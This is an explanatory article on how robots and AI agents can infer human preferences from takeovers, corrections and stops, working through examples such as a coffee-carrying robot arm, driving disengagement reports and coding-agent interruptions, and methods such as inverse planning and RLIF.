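# What a human takeover or correction communicates about preferences

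## What is a takeover, and how can it be read?

Machines that act on their own usually have a person watching who can step in. A test driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car, and a programmer follows the work of a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little help. An intervention is any act by which the person interrupts the machine. Many roboticists treat interventions as evidence of what people want, since people rarely step in without a reason. But the machine detects only the act, so to learn from it, the machine needs an assumption about why the person stepped in. What it learns depends on that assumption.

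Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table by the shortest route, which passes over an open laptop. The laptop's owner sees the cup coming, takes hold of the arm and pushes it sideways so that the cup goes around the laptop. She then lets go, having said nothing, and the arm sets the cup down. Tomorrow the arm will carry another cup across the same table.

The case combines two tasks from an experiment. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes how researchers asked people to teach a robot arm, by pushing it, to hold a cup upright and to go around a laptop. Many robots would learn nothing from such a push. Under impedance control, a common method, the arm yields to the hand for safety, then springs back towards its planned path once the hand lets go. If the owner releases it too early, the coffee swings back over the keyboard.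 The method in effect assumes that the plan was right and the push was a disturbance. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue instead that people often push on purpose because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what it should be doing.

### Takeovers, corrections and stops

The overseer is the person who watches and may intervene, and the learner is the machine that draws conclusions from the intervention. Overseers intervene in several ways, which give the learner different information.

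In a takeover, the overseer does all or part of the task in the machine's place. Safety drivers in self-driving cars are there to do this. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines a test driver in its rules, *Order to Adopt*, as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the car and can take physical control at any time. The department also publishes yearly reports of when safety drivers took control. The latest, announced in February (California DMV, 2026), covers more than 9 million miles of testing. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes a typical entry from an earlier year, in which a safety driver judged that the car was too close to the edge of its lane, switched off the autonomous mode and took over the driving.

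A correction changes what the machine is doing and then returns control to it. The standard example is a person pushing a robot arm by hand. The arm's motors keep running during the push, and in the model that Losey and colleagues use, the person's force and the robot's add together to move the arm. The laptop's owner changes the path the cup takes, but the arm still carries it.

A stop ends or pauses the behaviour and puts nothing in its place. Users of coding agents do this when they interrupt an agent while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and found such interruptions in 4.5% of turns. It counts them separately from "pushback", which is a message the user types after the agent has finished its turn, to correct it, reject its work or report a failure. A pushback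 message that asks for something different is a correction, not a stop.

The same overseer may be able to intervene in more than one of these ways. Futurism reported that, days after Tesla launched its robotaxis, the company's safety monitor tapped a "Stop in Lane" button on the touchscreen as one car was turning into a space that a delivery truck was already backing into. In Futurism's *The "Robo" Is Silent*, a passenger described another monitor moving from the passenger's seat to the driver's seat and steering the struggling car by hand.

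Researchers can easily measure whether the agent regains control after a takeover. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, treats each unbroken run of human steps as one intervention and computes a "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. But a handback does not by itself make a takeover a correction. If a driver takes the wheel for one difficult junction and then switches the automation back on, the learner still has a record of a human driving through that junction.

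### What the arm could learn

Four technical terms describe what a learner might revise after an intervention. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as the arm's path from shelf to table. A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each situation, including ones that have never come up.

A reward function describes in numbers how good each situation or trajectory is for the person. For the arm, it might add points for keeping the cup upright and staying near the table, and subtract points for passing above a laptop. The size of each number reflects how much that aspect matters. Value is the total reward expected from a situation onward. Just before the cup reaches the laptop, nothing bad has happened, so the reward at that moment is fine, but the value is low if the arm is about to carry hot liquid over the keyboard. People who step in early are often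 responding to something like value.

### Four readings of one push

A reading is an assumption about why the overseer intervened, and it determines what the learner concludes. Four readings matter here, and each would lead the learner to move the cup along a different path tomorrow.

The intervention can count as a penalty for whatever the arm was doing when it was grabbed, which makes the arm less likely to do it again. But the penalty carries no information about which route would be better. Next time the arm might go around the laptop, but it might just as easily pass over it at a greater height or leave the cup on the shelf, since none of these has been penalized yet.

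On the demonstration reading, the owner has shown the arm what to do, and next time it follows the curve that her hand drew. A learner that copies strictly will reproduce all of that curve, including any tilt of the cup that she caused by accident. Losey and colleagues point out that people pushing an arm with many joints seldom manage to change only what they meant to change. A more careful learner infers what reward function would make her curve a good one, and may conclude that she meant to avoid the laptop. A weaker reading takes the correction only as a preference for the changed trajectory over the original. The arm then learns that going round the laptop is better than going over it, but an even wider detour might be better still. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that most earlier research treats a correction in one of these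 two ways, as a new demonstration or as a preference.

The push can also mark a limit on acceptable behaviour. The owner tolerated everything the arm did until she reached for it. On this reading, her not intervening earlier also suggests that lifting the cup off the shelf and the first stretch across the table were acceptable. Wang and colleagues attribute this idea to work by Spencer and others, who use the moment of intervention to divide actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Tomorrow the arm may take any path that stays out of the forbidden region. If it still favours short routes, it will probably skim the edge of the laptop, which this reading allows.

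Finally, the push can be read as a message to the arm. On this reading, the owner chose it partly for what the arm would infer from it, as someone teaching a child to carry scissors might exaggerate pointing the blades down. She was plausibly trying to convey "keep drinks away from electronics", and an arm that infers this will go round a tablet as well as the laptop. It also need not repeat the full width of her detour, because she may have pushed further than necessary to make the point obvious.

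These differences are fairly small as long as the table looks the same, but they become clearer if the laptop is moved to the far end. An arm that has attached a penalty to its old route avoids a stretch of table that is now clear. A strict copier repeats the detour even though nothing is in the way, and might even pass over the laptop's new position. Under the limit reading, the arm's route depends on whether it drew the limit around a region of the table or around the laptop. An arm that interpreted the push as information about drinks and electronics goes round the laptop wherever it finds it.

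### When to step in, and what to do then

Wang and colleagues separate two decisions inside a correction. The person first judges that the robot is failing or about to fail and steps in, then chooses how to change what it is doing. In the coffee case, the time at which she takes hold of the arm reflects the first decision, and the direction of her push and the place where she lets go reflect the second. Wang and colleagues criticize research on learning from corrections for mostly studying where and how people move the robot and neglecting the decision to intervene.

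The readings differ in how much they use her two decisions, when to take over and how to move the arm. If the takeover is read as a penalty, only the timing matters, because the penalty applies to whatever the arm was doing at the moment of contact, whichever way she pushed it. If it is read as a demonstration, almost only the movement matters. The robot learns the same thing from her curve round the laptop whether she took hold of the arm at the edge of the keyboard or a little before it. Reading the takeover as a limit uses its timing and the fact that she had not intervened earlier. Reading it as a message uses both decisions and compares them with what she could have done instead. She could have stopped the arm or lifted the cup out of its grip. That she did neither suggests that she wanted the coffee delivered and objected only to the route.

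This is why the kind of intervention matters. A stop shows when the human intervened but very little about how to act instead, so a learner that treats interventions as demonstrations has nothing to copy, while one that looks for penalties or limits loses very little. A takeover can supply minutes of human driving, but much of it may be unrelated to why the driver took the wheel.

The timing of a takeover is also hard to pin down. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied cars whose assistance systems handle steering and speed while the driver supervises. They point out that a driver can begin to brake or steer while the system is still on, before the switch to manual driving is recorded. The driver's decision to act comes even earlier. Similarly, time passes between the owner seeing the cup and touching the metal arm,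 and the owner may have reacted to where the cup was going rather than where it was. A learner that attaches its penalty or limit to the moment of contact can therefore attach it to the wrong part of the path.

### Why the arm has to infer the reason

Losey and colleagues base their whole account on the fact that the arm doesn't have its owner's reward function. If it did, it could work out a good path without her help. Only she knows the objective, and objectives differ between people, between tasks and even from one day to the next, so an engineer cannot program the right one in at the factory.

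Overseers could explain their takeovers but seldom do. Someone who grabs a robot arm, for example, doesn't file a report. Even a formal duty to explain yields less than one might hope. California's reporting form has a field for the facts that caused each disengagement (the switch out of autonomous mode). Ward collected 6,584 reports for 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions, because each manufacturer generally filled in its own templates.

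The arm has to infer the owner's motive from her push, and several motives could explain it. She may dislike the path itself because she wants no liquid above her laptop, however steady the arm. She may accept the path but expect a failure because the grip looks loose. She may be in a hurry and think her route is quicker. Or she may distrust the machine and would have intervened whatever path it took. The push can be identical in all four cases, but depending on the motive, the right response next time could be a new route, a firmer grip, a faster motion, or no change.

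Real overseers show the same mixture. Drivers switch off their assistance systems because something ahead alarms them, but also to turn off the road or change lanes. Wang and Zhou wanted to study takeovers during ordinary lane keeping and car following, so reviewers used video and vehicle signals to remove planned manoeuvres and events whose context was unclear. This left 6,206 of the 16,446 recorded clips. A learner with access only to the brake pedal could not have sorted the clips this way.

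Many interventions with coding agents do concern the work itself. Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) most often said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's summary of usage data from the AI company Anthropic, reports that people also interrupt Anthropic's agent Claude Code because it is slow, because they want to take the next step themselves, or because the requirements have changed partway through. A user who changes the requirements may have had no complaint about the agent's earlier work. If so, an agent that counts the interruption as a penalty will learn to avoid work the user wanted.

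## How does a correction become evidence about what a person wants?

Most researchers infer a person's goal from a correction, such as a push on a robot's arm, in two steps. They work out how a person with a given goal would probably act, then look for the goals that make the observed action probable. Psychologists call this inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to actions.

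### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. Their model uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the product of these two terms by its total over all possible goals gives probabilities that add up to one.

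The likelihood requires a model of how people act. If the model assumed that people always take the best action, a single clumsy step could rule out their true goal for good. Baker and colleagues instead assumed that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual formula is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option as one that is a point worse, and at very high values she almost always picks the best.

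To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers gave a lower rating to a goal the dot could have reached faster through the gap. They did not lower that goal's rating when the dot took the same path around a solid wall. The viewers evidently considered a route the dot had not taken.

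Across 99 animations, a version of the model that allowed goals to change occasionally correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a much cruder rule, which used only the dot's latest move, reached 0.96. Most of the animations did not distinguish inverse planning from this rule. The difference came mainly from a small group in which the latest moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path favoured one.

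The experiment also tested only observers. The researchers designed the paths themselves, so the ratings are evidence of how people interpret movement, but they don't show that someone who pushes a robot chooses her push according to the formula. Roboticists borrowed the noisily rational model as an assumption, and it needs separate tests on people who intervene.

### A choice from a set of options

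The gap in the wall mattered because it gave the dot another option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account of feedback on this idea. They treat anything a person does to a robot as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. The choice is often implicit, since nobody has shown her a list. The chance of what she did is then

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

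The sum includes the options she passed over, so a learner that uses this formula has to assume what those options were. It also needs a rule that turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward function scores trajectories and can't directly score a shove or a button press.

For a correction, the options are all the displacements that the person could have given the arm at that moment. Each one corresponds to the planned path bent smoothly through the new position, with the same start and end. For a stop, the person can only do nothing, which corresponds to the rest of the planned path, or switch the robot off, which corresponds to the path so far followed by standing still. A stop is therefore evidence that the person prefers a motionless robot to the rest of the plan.

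The other readings fit the same scheme but use different sets of options. If the learner treats the corrected path as a full demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown it. If it treats the correction only as an improvement, the options are the original path and the corrected one.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. When a person demonstrates a path around the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad and that reaching the goal is good, since she could have shown paths that didn't reach it. A correction that produces a similar path is evidence only about the rug, because all the possible corrections end at the goal. Likewise, the push in the coffee example is evidence that the owner wants the cup delivered, but only if the options the arm considers include the owner stopping it or taking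 the cup away. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and suggest that robots could learn from it too.

The learner cannot observe which options the person was implicitly choosing from, so it can easily assume the wrong set. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and a small example shows how much the assumption matters.

### The laptop case in numbers

Suppose there are three paths for the cup. Path A crosses the laptop, B makes a small detour and C a wide one. The owner has one of two motives. Either she minds having coffee above her laptop, in which case A is worth 0 to her and both detours are worth 2, or she only wants speed, in which case A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Before the push the arm treats the two motives as equally likely, and β is 1. The formula then gives these chances of her picking each path:

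| Path | Reward if she minds the laptop | Chance she picks it | Reward if she only wants speed | Chance she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 0 | 6% | 2 | 67% |
| B, small detour | 2 | 47% | 1 | 24% |
| C, wide detour | 2 | 47% | 0 | 9% |

The arm was following A, and she pushed it onto B. If she chose from all three paths, the chance of her choosing B was 0.47 if she minds the laptop and 0.24 if she is in a hurry. The probability that she minds the laptop is therefore 0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 0.24), or 0.66. Had she pushed the arm onto C, the probability would be 0.84, because somebody in a hurry would rarely choose such a wide detour.

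Now suppose the arm takes the push to mean only that B is better than A. With C out of the set, a person who minds the laptop picks B 88% of the time and a person who wants speed picks it 27% of the time, so the probability that the owner minds the laptop rises to 0.77. The earlier, lower figure is right if she considered the wide detour and decided against it, and 0.77 is right if she never thought of it or couldn't reach that far. The push is the same in both cases, so the arm can't tell from it which figure is right.

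A stop can be stronger evidence about what a person wants than a small correction. Suppose a motionless arm is worth 1 to an owner who wants to protect the laptop, since she gets no coffee but no spill either, and 0 to an owner who wants speed. The laptop-protecting owner would stop the arm on path A 73% of the time, and the owner who wants speed would stop it 12% of the time. Starting from even odds, a stop therefore raises the probability that she wants to protect the laptop to 0.86. It doesn't indicate whether she would prefer path B or path C.

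On the limit reading, the direction of the push doesn't matter. The arm's model is that people interrupt 90% of unacceptable paths and 10% of acceptable ones. Path A is unacceptable only if she minds the laptop, so after the push the probability that she minds it is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.90. This is the highest of the figures, but it depends on her rarely interrupting without cause. If she is nervous and interrupts 30% of acceptable paths, it falls to 0.75.

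If the arm treats the correction as a penalty, it only lowers the score of path A and forms no belief about her preferences, so there is no such figure. A penalty becomes evidence about preferences only when the learner adds an assumption about what the person wanted instead. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished robots according to how well the robots performed relative to expectations, and therefore treat a punishment as evidence that the person expected a better trajectory. If the arm assumes that she expected B, the calculation is the same as the comparison of B with A, and gives 0.77.

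These calculations also depend on β. When she picks B from all three paths, the probability that she minds the laptop is 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.66 at β = 1, and 0.91 at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the evidence becomes a strict rule that the chosen path must be at least as good as all the others. B is never the best path for someone who only wants speed, so one push would then rule out that motive. An arm that assumes people choose more precisely than they do will draw firm conclusions from a casual nudge.

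### How robots learned from a push

A real robot arm can take far more than three paths, and it has to respond while the person is still holding it. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups of roboticists found ways to approximate the calculation quickly enough. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and others presented the first versions of one method at conferences in 2017 and 2018, and Losey and colleagues brought the work together in a 2021 article.

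Their robot scores a path by its features, which are measurable aspects such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the table. An engineer supplies the list of features, and the robot has to learn how much each one matters to the person:

reward of a path = θ · Φ(path)

Here Φ (phi) is the list of feature totals along the path and θ (theta) is the list of weights. The dot means the robot multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results.

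The push itself lasts only a moment and moves the arm at one point. To get from there to a whole path, the robot bends its plan in the direction of the force. It spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points and keeps the two ends fixed. It then treats the bent path as the one the person intended. The model assumes that she is noisily rational and dislikes effort, so she tends to make pushes that improve the path a lot for little work. After some approximations, Losey and colleagues arrive at a short update rule:

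new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

The robot raises the weight of each feature that is higher on the intended path than on the planned one, and lowers the weight of each feature that is lower. The number α (alpha) controls the size of these changes. The robot then replans the rest of its movement with the new weights.

Suppose both weights start at 0 and α is 1. The push lowers the feature "closeness to the laptop" from 0.8 to 0.3 and accidentally raises "tilt of the cup" from 0.1 to 0.2. The new weights are −0.5 for closeness and +0.1 for tilt. The robot will now keep away from the laptop, including on parts of the route where the owner didn't push it. It will also slightly favour a tilted cup.

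To run quickly, the rule keeps only a single best guess for the weights, whereas the laptop example gave a probability for each motive. The robot also plans as though it will know the true weights at the next moment, so it never acts just to find out more. In a small simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the rule with a fuller calculation that kept the probabilities. They measured regret, which is how far the robot falls short of the best possible behaviour. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, regret was 0.62 with the quick rule and 0.55 with the fuller calculation. The researchers considered this loss negligible compared with that of a robot that learned nothing.

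Ten people then tried the method on a real arm carrying a cup. Their three tasks were to make it hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Each person also worked with an arm under impedance control, which learned nothing from pushes. With the learning robot, people used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got movements closer to the desired ones. They rated how well each robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot an average of 5.1 and the other robot 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable, though. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

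These results show that the rule can recover a preference from pushes, at least when the robot's list of features includes the right one. They are weaker evidence about why people push, because the researchers chose the objective, showed participants the desired path and asked them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible. Nobody was pushing out of impatience or distrust. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

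### Learning one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues call the tilted cup in the example above unintended learning. To reduce it, they tried having the robot update only the weight for the feature that changed the most after each push. In the example, the robot would set the weight for closeness to −0.5 and leave the weight for tilt at 0. The person can still correct the tilt with a later push.

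In the first test, a simulated person tended to pull the robot towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all features at once, and at 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time.

The results with twelve real people were more mixed. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method disturbed the cup's angle less but learned the height less well. It made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed, but in both tasks it led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes.

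The restriction assumes that the largest change is the one the person meant to make. The robot misinterprets the correction if she meant to change two things together, or if an accidental change was larger than the intended one.

### When several pushes belong together

If the laptop's owner pushes the arm onto path B on two separate days, the arm can multiply the probabilities of the two pushes under each motive. The probability that she minds the laptop then rises from 0.66 after one push to 0.79 after two. Jeon and colleagues give the general formula for combining feedback this way, which holds only if, for any given motive, one push doesn't affect the next.

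That condition often fails within a single task, because people fix problems in stages. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a pair of robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves that arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag, and her second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that learns from only the first push infers that she doesn't care about the bag.

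The method scores the whole sequence of pushes by adding up the rewards of the paths resulting from each push, counting later ones more heavily, and subtracting the effort of pushing. It then compares this score with the best one that a person with a given set of weights could have achieved in the same number of pushes. The closer the actual sequence comes to that best score, the more probable those weights are. Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computing, so the robot does this before the task begins.

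Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to infer which of three possible reward functions they were working from. It was right 82% of the time when it treated the pushes as a sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied a good deal between participants, and the researchers had again assigned the preferences.

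The final path is sometimes enough without the sequence of corrections. In a simpler experiment with 15 people and simulated robots, Li and colleagues found that the final path worked about as well as the sequence when people had only one robot to correct. People could get that robot's path nearly right, so it reflected most of what they wanted. When they had to keep two robots in formation, no final path could show everything they cared about, and learning from the final path became less accurate.

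### When the person's reason is not on the list

In all of these experiments, the robot was choosing among explanations that included the true one. Outside the laboratory, a person may well care about something the robot cannot represent. Suppose the owner pushed the arm onto path B because the cup was coming too close to her body, but the arm can consider only the two motives in the table. Their probabilities must still add up to one, so the arm assigns 0.66 to "minds the laptop", although the laptop had nothing to do with her push. If she makes the same correction again, the arm becomes more confident in this wrong answer, raising its probability to 0.79.

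In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) criticized the earlier methods, including the one Bajcsy had worked on. They argue that even a robot that carefully tracks its uncertainty considers only which of its hypotheses is correct, not whether any of them is.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot estimate β together with the weights, whereas earlier researchers had fixed its value in advance. The estimate is high if some set of weights explains what the person did, because her behaviour then looks purposeful, and low if none does, because she then looks erratic whatever her goal. Similarly, in the maze experiment, the model that allowed changes of goal fitted the viewers' ratings best at a β of 2.0. The model with one fixed goal fitted best at 0.5, because it could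 account for detours only as noise.

A low β also limits the damage, because each push changes the robot's probabilities less. At β = 0, a person would be equally likely to make any push, whatever her motive, so a push is no evidence for one motive over another and the probabilities don't change. Bobu and colleagues call the estimate of β the robot's "situational confidence".

The researchers first tested the method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, and the robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly spread its probability over all the weights with low confidence,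 because distance from the person was not on its list.

When the starting position changed, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also happened to keep it away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This is a serious weakness in the method, which can detect that a reason is missing from its list only when the person's behaviour doesn't also fit a reason on the list.

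The robot also made the opposite mistake. It measured closeness to the table along the whole path, so the mathematically best demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy to the robot even though the feature was on its list. It identified the preference clearly only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

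Corrections need a faster method, because the arm must react during the push. Bobu and colleagues have the robot compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Suppose she pushes the arm hard to one side and the cup also ends up slightly lower. A light downward push would have lowered it just as much, so height was probably not what she was trying to change. The robot then scales its update:

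new θ = old θ + α × p × (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

This rule adds a factor, p, to the earlier one. It is roughly the probability that the listed features explain the push. When p is 1, the robot learns as before, and when p is 0, it doesn't change the weights. To find out which pushes should get a high p, the researchers first collected pushes from twelve people whose reasons for pushing had been assigned by the researchers.

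In a further study, twelve people corrected a robot in four tasks, and in two of these the feature they were correcting was missing from the robot's list. In those two tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, and its weights changed less along the way. In the other two there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, although they did not rate it as any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

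Those last ratings make sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants. An arm that doesn't learn from a push it can't explain will bring the cup just as close to its owner's body tomorrow. Bobu and colleagues suggest that for robots that assist people at close quarters, it may be appropriate to dismiss such pushes and carry on. To the owner, this would look much like the older impedance control. For collaborative tasks, they suggest that the robot stop and ask, which seems better whenever the person has time to answer.

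A longer list of features only partly solves the problem. The more features the robot can represent, the more likely some combination of weights will fit any single push, even one made for a reason missing from the list. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a longer list would need many varied corrections before the misfit became visible. They tested only simple movements with a few features.

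Low confidence is also ambiguous. The person may care about something the robot cannot represent, or she may not choose her pushes the way the noisily rational model assumes, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. For example, an owner who lunges at the robot's arm in alarm may shove it in an awkward direction even though she cares only about the laptop, which the robot can represent.

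## What if a takeover is read as a penalty?

A learner that treats takeovers as penalties only has to find behaviour that leads to fewer of them, without a theory of what the overseer was thinking. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) built a method on this idea, called reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, and later researchers often compare their own methods with it. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In RLIF, the step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so a run earns the highest possible total, 0, when nobody intervenes.

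### From a single −1 to a new route

In each round of training, the learner runs its current policy while a person watches. When she intervenes, the program scores the preceding step −1, and she may control the robot for a few steps before handing it back. Every step, including the ones she controlled, goes into a growing data set, and the learner retrains on all of it.

The penalty falls on one step, but it also lowers the value of earlier steps. Suppose the coffee arm takes ten steps a second and its owner grabs it at step 30, over the keyboard. Step 29 receives a reward of −1. Luo and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step, so if a takeover always follows, step 28 has a value of −0.99 and step 10 has a value of about −0.83. Now suppose that on another run the arm turned aside at step 10 and its owner didn't intervene. Turning aside has a value of 0, so the arm learns to do that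 instead. The values of steps 1 to 9 then rise to 0 too, because those steps no longer lead to a takeover.

The owner's movement still has some influence because her steps score 0 unless another penalty follows. The learner may copy the curve she drew, but it can also find a better one.

### Judging well and acting well

Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it would learn to stay out of such situations if it tried to avoid interventions instead.

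Their model of the overseer separates these two abilities. She has a policy of her own for when she takes over, which may be clumsy, and a separate sense of value with which she judges the learner. She intervenes with this probability:

P(intervention) = β if Q(her action) > Q(learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q is her estimate of the value of taking an action now and acting sensibly afterwards. δ (delta) is the shortfall she tolerates, and β is the probability that she follows the rule, which is different from the β in the noisily rational formula. The researchers set β to 0.95. If δ is 1 and her own next move is worth 10, she steps in 95% of the time when the learner's move is worth 8 and 5% of the time when it is worth 9.5.

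Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with two methods that imitate the overseer. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes control and the learner copies the expert's actions. The overseers were computer programs of varying skill. The tasks included turning a pen with a simulated hand, scored by success rate, and making a two-legged figure walk, scored on a scale where a good reference policy gets 100.

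| Task, and the overseer's own score | RLIF, takeovers follow the value rule | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker, about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With well-timed takeovers, RLIF far outperformed its weakest overseers, while the imitator scored lower when the overseer was less skilled. With randomly timed takeovers (the random column), RLIF's scores on the walking task almost matched the overseer's own. Random penalties carry no information about the task, so RLIF was probably working much like imitation, learning from the overseer's steps, most of which scored 0.

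The comparison somewhat favours RLIF because the two methods learned from different takeovers. RLIF's simulated overseers followed the value rule that the method assumes, whereas HG-DAgger's stepped in when the two actions differed by more than a threshold. Copying could also do very well when a skilled overseer was in control most of the time. HG-DAgger scored 113 when the best walking overseer took over at random for 85% of the steps.

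In a further test on the walking task, Luo and colleagues varied the overseer's judgement separately from her skill. When her judgement was best, RLIF scored about 100 or more at every level of skill. When it was worst, RLIF scored 79 with the most skilled overseer and 34 with the least skilled. RLIF therefore depends much more on the overseer's judgement than on her skill.

The researchers also had a person supervise a real robot arm with a hand-held controller. The arm started from five mediocre demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, it fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. In a second task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds. These results show that a person's timing can be good enough in practice, at least when attempts last five seconds and the supervisor is there to train the robot.

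### What the theory guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[V(best) − V(judge), V(best) − V(own)] + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

V is the value of following a policy from the start. "Judge" is the policy behind the overseer's sense of value, and "own" is the policy she uses when she takes over. The learner does nearly as well as the better of the two. The corresponding guarantee for DAgger contains only her own policy, so it gets weaker if she acts badly. The last term, the slack, grows with her tolerance δ, with ε, which measures how often the learned policy departs from hers, and with the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.5 and departures in a fifth of situations, the slack is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or 10 points on a scale with a maximum of 100.

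The proof assumes that the overseer applies her rule in every situation, that she follows it more often than not, and that she would not interrupt either of her own two policies. Even then, the guarantee may not rule out earning no reward at all. Suppose the only reward is for delivering the coffee, and the discount reduces that reward by 1% for each step the arm waits before setting off. An overseer who tolerates a shortfall of more than 1% never has a reason to step in, even if the arm keeps waiting. Her δ is small, but an arm that never moves always departs from her policy, so the slack in the guarantee is at least the whole value of the coffee. The simulated overseers in Luo and colleagues' experiments tolerated a shortfall of about 3%.

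Real overseers would probably lose patience with a robot that did nothing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight people in which takeovers tended to follow a stall in the robot's progress rather than a single poor action. That counts against the shortfall model, but it helps the penalty reading, because the robot can also be penalized for doing nothing.

### A robot that predicts its own disengagements

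In some tasks, doing nothing is never an option. Three years before RLIF, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used disengagements to train a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off the autonomy when the robot hit something or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put the robot back on the sidewalk.

Their method scores actions indirectly. A neural network takes the current camera image and a series of planned steering commands, and predicts how likely a disengagement is at each coming step. The robot considers thousands of such plans, picks the one with the lowest total predicted likelihood of disengagement, carries out its first command and plans again.

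The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot travelled 87.5 m on average before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 m for a robot trained to copy good driving. Further training on data from a different 1.3 km stretch raised the first robot's average there from 101 m to 218 m.

A third robot learned from the same data by ordinary reinforcement learning, with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, and managed only 2 m. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild that method without its original code, so the figure may understate its performance. Still, the best and worst robots both learned from the same penalty, which suggests that how a takeover is read matters less here than how the learning algorithm uses that reading.

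Kahn and colleagues' robot could only change its heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by parking. The designers had therefore already specified part of the task, which was to keep moving, although Kahn and colleagues write that their approach doesn't require knowledge of the task because the disengagements specify it.

### When the reaction comes late

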